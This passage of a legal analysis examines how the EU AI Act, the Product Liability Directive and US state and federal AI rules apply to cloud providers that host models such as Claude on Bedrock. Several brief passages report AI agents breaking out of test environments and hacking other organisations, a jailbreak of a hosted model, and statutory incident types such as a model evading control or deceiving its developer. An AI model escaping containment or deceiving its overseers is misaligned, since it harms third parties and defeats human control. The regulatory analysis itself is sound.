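Most faults in the quality of answers would not be serious incidents. The guidelines cover security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, and malfunctions that lead directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The fault that put Thai words into Claude's answers in 2025 would not have qualified unless it had led to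 one of these results. It is also debatable whether a compiler fault on a host's servers is a malfunction of the model, though the AI Office could rely on the word "indirectly" to treat it as one.

Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties only if they publish certain information about the model. The information must cover the technical means of integrating the model and, where applicable, the right configuration. This helps hosts, because missing instructions were one reason the same open-weight model gave different answers on different platforms.

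### Four hosts under the Act

A host that resells an unchanged closed model, as AWS does with Claude, does not become its provider. The main exception is that when a developer has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a system for the EU market becomes the model's provider in the developer's place. The guidelines don't cover a host that offers such a model by itself, but the same reasoning would probably apply.

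A host that quantizes an open-weight model is also unlikely to become a provider. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that publishing the weights on another company's site does not make that company the provider. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the usual test is how much computation the modification took, and quantization takes very little.

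This test works poorly for compression, because a host can ruin a model with little computation. CompactifAI's heavily compressed gpt-oss-120b did far worse at mathematics than the best hosts' copies. The Commission calls the compute test only "indicative", so it could still treat such a host as a provider. It would have little reason to do so if compression had only made the model worse at mathematics, but more reason if it had also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

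Fine-tuning is the case the compute test was designed for. The company that fine-tunes a model normally becomes the provider of the new version if

computation used for the modification > computation used for the original / 3

A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. Suppose a developer trained an open-weight model with 40 billion active parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens. The training took about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 1.2 × 10²⁴. A host that fine-tuned all of the model on 10 billion tokens would use about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.2 percent of the threshold. It would have to train the model on about 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. Reinforcement learning could bring a host closer to the threshold, because the computation used to generate training text also counts.

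If the host doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The model in the example is below the systemic-risk threshold, so the host would become a provider after training it on about 140 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Companies that fine-tune a model can therefore take on legal duties much sooner if its developer keeps the training figures secret.

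A host that exceeds the threshold must document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the host must also meet all the systemic-risk duties for the new version, including notifying the Commission within two weeks. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

Whether a host that sells a model under its own brand is the model's provider depends on where the model came from. A host that pays another company to develop a model and then places it on the market is the provider, an example the guidelines include. A host that only renames an existing model is harder to classify. It uses its own trademark, but it neither developed nor commissioned the model, and it is not the first to supply it if the model is already on sale in the EU. On a literal reading, the original developer remains the provider.

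A practical argument for the opposite reading is that customers who know only the host's brand may not know whose documentation to request. The Act expressly makes a company a provider if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk AI system. But it has no such rule for models, which favours the literal reading.

### What is in force in December 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
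| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 9, 2026 | The new product liability rules begin |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2, 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The 2027 deadline for older models applies to several models that cloud providers have hosted, including DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4, which both came out before August 2, 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b three days after that date, so it had to comply from the start.

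Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models, and require them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. The office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. A bank that builds on Claude through AWS could use it to report that Anthropic had failed in its duties, but the complaint would not cover AWS's hosting of the model.

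The Commission's first formal investigations may involve OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, both companies' AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, so it is uncertain whether it covers incidents during tests.

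In an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, some campaigners argue that the EU should rely less on what developers tell it and be able to verify their claims about matters such as computation and test results. Cloud providers could help, since they rent out much of the computing power and can measure how much a developer uses. But the Commission's powers to request information about general-purpose models are aimed at the models' providers, so it might have to rely on hosts to volunteer the information.

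The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, education and credit assessment, now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

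The delay affects hosts indirectly. A company that provides a high-risk system must make it appropriately accurate and robust, which is the closest the Act comes to regulating wrong answers. It must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of tools, services and components that it builds into the system, covering the information, technical access and other help they will give. If a software company builds a credit-scoring system on Bedrock, the requirement for a written agreement arguably covers AWS as well as Anthropic. That could give the company a legal basis for asking AWS how it tests Claude after a software update, but only from December 2027.

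### The new Product Liability Directive

The guidelines on general-purpose models apply only to the AI Act, so a host that is not a provider under the Act can still be liable for a defective product. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

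The directive classifies software as a product, even when the customer uses it over the internet, which settles a long debate. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) lists AI systems and software as a service among the products covered. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for defects in that software.

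A "related service" is a digital service that a product needs to perform one or more of its functions, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system. A "component" is anything built into or connected with a product, including software and related services. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* includes the provider of a related service among the "economic operators" in a product's supply chain.

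Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes are excluded. Claimants can recover financial losses that result from one of these harms, but not purely financial losses. If Claude gives a bank's client bad investment advice, then whoever caused the mistake, the client cannot use the directive to recover the money lost.

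An injured person can sue the product's manufacturer and the manufacturer of a defective component. A company counts as the manufacturer if it puts its own name on a product and presents itself as having made it, so a host that renames a model takes on more risk under product liability law than under the AI Act. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. A distributor is liable only if it fails to identify one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. When several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

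### A wrong dose from a faulty server

Suppose a company launches a health app in the EU in January 2027 and runs it on Claude through Bedrock. A user asks how much of a medicine to take. The right answer is 5 milligrams, but a fault in the serving stack on AWS's servers drops the most probable token, and the app answers 50. The user takes that dose and ends up in hospital.

Product liability law covers physical injury, and the user can sue the app company as the manufacturer of the app. It is less clear whether the user can also sue AWS.

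The argument for holding AWS liable begins with the fact that the app cannot answer questions without Bedrock, so Bedrock fits the definition of a related service, and therefore of a component. The app company chose to build Bedrock in, which is another condition for holding a component's manufacturer liable. The serving stack is also software that AWS operates, and the directive covers software that people reach through a cloud. AWS could not rely on its disclaimers, because a contract cannot limit an injured person's rights under the directive.

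AWS's best defence is that information is not a product. The directive's recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, exclude the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021, the Court of Justice applied the same principle under the old directive to a newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. AWS could argue that "50 milligrams" is also just wrong advice.

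The comparison is weaker when a software fault causes the mistake. The newspaper printed exactly what its author had written, whereas the app's model calculated the right token and faulty software discarded it. The recitals justify including software partly because it can cause damage "through its execution", which describes this fault well. The defence would be much stronger if the servers had worked correctly and Claude had been wrong about the medicine.

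AWS could also argue that it supplies general infrastructure, much like the internet connections that the recitals exclude from related services. This argument is good for a bare virtual machine on which the customer installs its own model, but less convincing for Bedrock, where AWS runs the model and returns the answer. A better argument is that customers know language models make mistakes, so nobody is entitled to expect a safe dose from one without further checks. That might shift most of the blame to the app company, which chose to give medical answers without checking them.

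The case for liability looks stronger when the host's own software caused the error, the error caused physical harm, and the host ran the model instead of just renting out a machine. No court has yet decided such a case under the new directive. Even if AWS lost, its customer agreement could require the app company to reimburse it.

The host's position is worse with open-weight models. If the app used DeepSeek V3.2 on Bedrock, AWS would be running the service without the developer's help and earning money from it. If DeepSeek's release of the weights counted as non-commercial, the user could not sue DeepSeek over the model. DeepSeek might not qualify for that exemption because it also sells access to its models, but a claim against AWS would be simpler either way. The user might also argue that AWS imported the model into the EU, which could make AWS liable for defects in the weights as well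 as in its own software.

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 was already on sale in November, so a claim about that model alone might fall under the old rules, which did not clearly cover software. The directive should cover a new app built on the model as a separate product. A substantial update to an older service could also count as a new product, but courts will have to decide whether replacing a compiler or changing the batching is substantial enough.

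### Proving that the server was at fault

The user would struggle to prove any of this without help, because the same question might get the right answer a minute later. The directive therefore lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes that point excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

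These rules work only if the evidence exists. With zero data retention, AWS would have no copy of the prompt or the reply to disclose. It might still have records of the software version, the servers that handled the request and any complaints from other customers. The app company could keep its own copy of each answer, with the request ID and the time. A user's screenshot would show what the app answered, but not which company's software had changed the dose.

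## United States law and proposals on developers and hosts

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. The main rules for frontier models come from California and New York, and both states regulate the companies that train models, not the cloud providers that host them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to check some of their customers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, omits those duties. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter of the two.

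| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Who has duties | Developers and operators of large clusters | Developers | Developers |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a developer | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30%, if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
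| Maximum fine for a cluster operator | $50,000, then $100,000, up to $10 million in total | None | None |

### The cluster duties in SB 1047

The bill's text appears in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The bill defines a computing cluster as a set of machines that can train AI, are connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and can perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An operator's duties would have begun when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", generally one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The smallest such cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in 11.6 days at full speed, or in about five weeks at a more realistic third of that speed.

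For these customers, the operator would have had to:

1. Record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose.
2. Assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model.
3. Repeat these checks each time a returning customer used that much computing power.
4. Keep the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times.
5. Keep records of all this for seven years and show them to the state's Attorney General on request.
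6. Be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

An analysis by the California State Assembly described these as "know your customer" requirements, the term for banks' identity checks. The fines were small for companies of this size. A first fine of $50,000 would be 0.05 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run.

The duties suited a company that rents out chips, as AWS does when Anthropic trains Claude on its machines, but they would hardly have affected Bedrock. If a model needs 200 billion operations to process a token, a bank would have to send it 500 trillion tokens to use 10²⁶ operations. The cloud provider's shutdown duty covered only models under the customer's control, and a bank that calls Claude does not control it. Developers also had a shutdown duty, but only for copies they controlled, and AWS runs the copy on Bedrock. Neither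 shutdown duty clearly covered a closed model on another company's cloud.

SB 1047 would also have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to another company in exchange for access to the developer's products. Anthropic, for example, could not have required AWS to accept that liability as a condition of hosting Claude.

### Whether SB 53 covers a host

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train such a model. It counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

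Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they must summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the Attorney General can sue for fines, which apply only to large developers.

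The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
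- Theft of a model's weights, or unauthorized access or changes to them, that leads to death or injury.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

Few of the failures that customers of hosted models have experienced come close to meeting this definition. The faults that degraded Claude in 2025 would not count, and neither would the jailbreak that Amazon found in Claude Fable 5, since no harm from it is publicly known. Even the theft of a model's weights from a cloud provider's servers would count only if someone was hurt. SB 1047 had a broader definition, which included thefts and failures of safeguards that demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm.

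A cloud provider that only hosts a model does not fall under SB 53. AWS deploys Claude, as the law defines the term, by making it available to customers. But only frontier developers have duties when they deploy a model, and AWS did not train Claude. Renting Anthropic the chips does not give AWS these duties, because Anthropic started the training. Owning shares in Anthropic does not either, because the law counts affiliates only to decide whether a developer is large, and an affiliate must control the developer, be controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it.

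A host could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a model, but on the most natural reading, only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations itself. That threshold is much higher than the EU's usual one, which is a third of the original model's training computation. Google, and perhaps Amazon and Microsoft, may be frontier developers because of their own models. But the law requires a company to report incidents involving "its frontier models", which most likely means the ones it trained, so Google would have to report an incident with Gemini but not one with Claude on Google Cloud.

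As under the EU's Code of Practice, the reporting period starts only when the developer learns of an incident, and the host has no duty to pass on what it knows. The state might learn of an incident on Bedrock late or never. AWS could report voluntarily, because the state also accepts reports from the public. California could close most of this gap by requiring hosts to notify the developer within a few days of learning about a possible incident.

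### New York's version

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment to the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026. The amendment's text (New York State Senate, 2026) uses California's definitions of a frontier developer and a critical safety incident but sets a stricter deadline for reporting incidents. Developers have 72 hours, which can begin as soon as they learn enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

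One clause of the Act might apply to hosts. Large developers must file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, and the state can fine "any person" $1,000 a day who "develops, deploys, or operates" a large frontier model in New York without one. AWS operates Claude on Bedrock, but it probably has nothing to file for Claude because only large developers must file. At worst, it might be fined if Anthropic failed to file. AWS could guard against that by checking the list of filers that the state will publish.

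The Act also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. In a case involving Bedrock, that could be AWS. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul's memo approving the original law allowed for gaps in what a developer knows about its model after an unaffiliated company has modified it. Anthropic has similar gaps in what it knows about Claude on Bedrock, even when the model is unmodified. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements, so it could ask developers how they will get incident information from their hosts.

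### Cloud providers as regulators' intermediaries

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues made a broader case for duties like those in SB 1047. Governments often rely on what developers report about themselves and have few ways to check it. But frontier developers need tens of thousands of chips, and few companies can supply that many. Heim and colleagues therefore proposed that these companies help enforce AI rules, much as banks do with rules against money laundering.

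Cloud providers would secure models and data against theft, keep records of how much computing power each customer uses, verify what customers tell the government, and enforce the rules by cutting off customers who break them. The record keeping would be easy, since cloud providers already collect much of the information for billing. Security would be harder. Heim and colleagues judged existing measures probably good enough against opportunistic attackers but not against well-funded experts.

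To verify the size of a training run, a cloud provider does not have to read the customer's code or data. It can estimate

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Suppose a customer runs 40,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 34 percent of that peak. The total is about 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations. If the customer has told the government that it trained nothing above 10²⁶, the cloud provider can ask for an explanation. Power use and the traffic between chips help the provider distinguish training from answering users' requests. But the provider can't tell from these measurements which data the customer used or whether it ran a promised safety test. Heim and colleagues hoped that trusted hardware would eventually let customers prove these facts without revealing anything else.

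The proposal leaves out services that offer ready-made models, such as Bedrock, although Heim and colleagues noted that the same roles could help if governments wanted to regulate them. Enforcement would be easier there because AWS installs Bedrock's models itself and knows which one is running, while a company that rents out bare machines would have to inspect a customer's code to recognize and block a particular model. Privacy would be harder to protect, because checking how people use a hosted model can mean reading their prompts.

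### Objections to the proposal

Heim and colleagues discussed the main objections to their plan. Records of computing use can reveal business secrets, and foreign customers may not trust a cloud provider that reports to the US government. In 2022, the government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Heim and colleagues replied that their plan would cover only a few large companies, and that cloud providers could limit their reports to suspected violations. This is a good answer for training runs but not for hosted models, which have far more customers.

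Developers could also evade the checks by disguising a training run, though this would waste expensive computing power, or by splitting it among several cloud providers so that each sees only a part. Heim and colleagues argued that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below a well-chosen threshold. That holds for a run of 10²⁷ operations and a threshold of 10²⁶, but a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would need only two providers. Cloud providers could detect split runs by sharing information, but sharing it with competitors raises antitrust concerns. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules, so Heim and colleagues considered international agreement essential.

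The objection about market power is that compliance costs could keep smaller cloud providers out and strengthen the largest ones. The largest providers also develop models or have close financial ties to developers, which gives them a reason to help conceal violations. Heim and colleagues suggested outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly limits on such partnerships. Amazon chose to tell the government about the Fable 5 jailbreak despite its large stake in Anthropic. This is some evidence that a host will report a partner, but one voluntary report does not show that hosts would reliably report their partners' violations.

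### The plan to identify foreign customers

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted a narrower version of this idea, requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out. As Heim and colleagues explain, the rule would have made American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of all foreign customers, whatever those customers used the machines for. A federal advisory committee on telecommunications had already criticized such a broad requirement as ineffective against cyberattacks, bad for privacy and harmful to American companies' competitiveness.

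President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) lists it as defunct. The proposed rule also rested on an order from Trump's first term, so it kept part of its legal basis, but the Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized it.

Even a final rule might not have helped much in June 2026, when export controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. By checking account holders, AWS would have learned that a customer was an American bank, but not which of its employees were foreign.

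### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, asks developers to cooperate voluntarily. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for a decision on its model, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing. PBS names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the participating companies. It also reports that Trump had cancelled an earlier signing event because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's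 lead over China.

The order gives hosts no separate role, but Amazon could take part as the developer of Nova or as a trusted partner that gets another company's model early. A host needs a copy of a model before launch to install and test it, and the order does not specify whether providing that copy counts as a release to a trusted partner. If it does, AWS might have to wait up to 30 days before it can start this work.

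The order also requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government can work together to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse deals with flaws in software, not jailbreaks of models, so it would not clearly cover a report like Amazon's. The government can also act outside the voluntary framework, as it did ten days later when it imposed export controls on Fable 5.

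### Three proposals in Congress

Three major proposals before Congress in December 2026, none of which is law, would go further than the executive order. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals would not override stronger state laws.

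The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representative Jay Obernolte announced it on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan as the main Democratic sponsor (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). That version would have required large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote that it would also have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

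Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The reported duties fall on developers or apply to a model's release, and it is not clear that any of the three would bind a company that only hosts models. Much would depend on the definitions. If "release" in the MONITOR Act included adding a model to a cloud service, AWS would have to check for approval before offering it. This requirement would matter most for open-weight models from foreign developers, whom American regulators may struggle to reach directly.

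The SAFE AI Act could make a developer liable for a host's mistake. If a fault in AWS's serving software led Claude to delete another company's files, Anthropic might be liable even though it has no access to AWS's servers. Government evaluators working inside Anthropic would have no access to them either.
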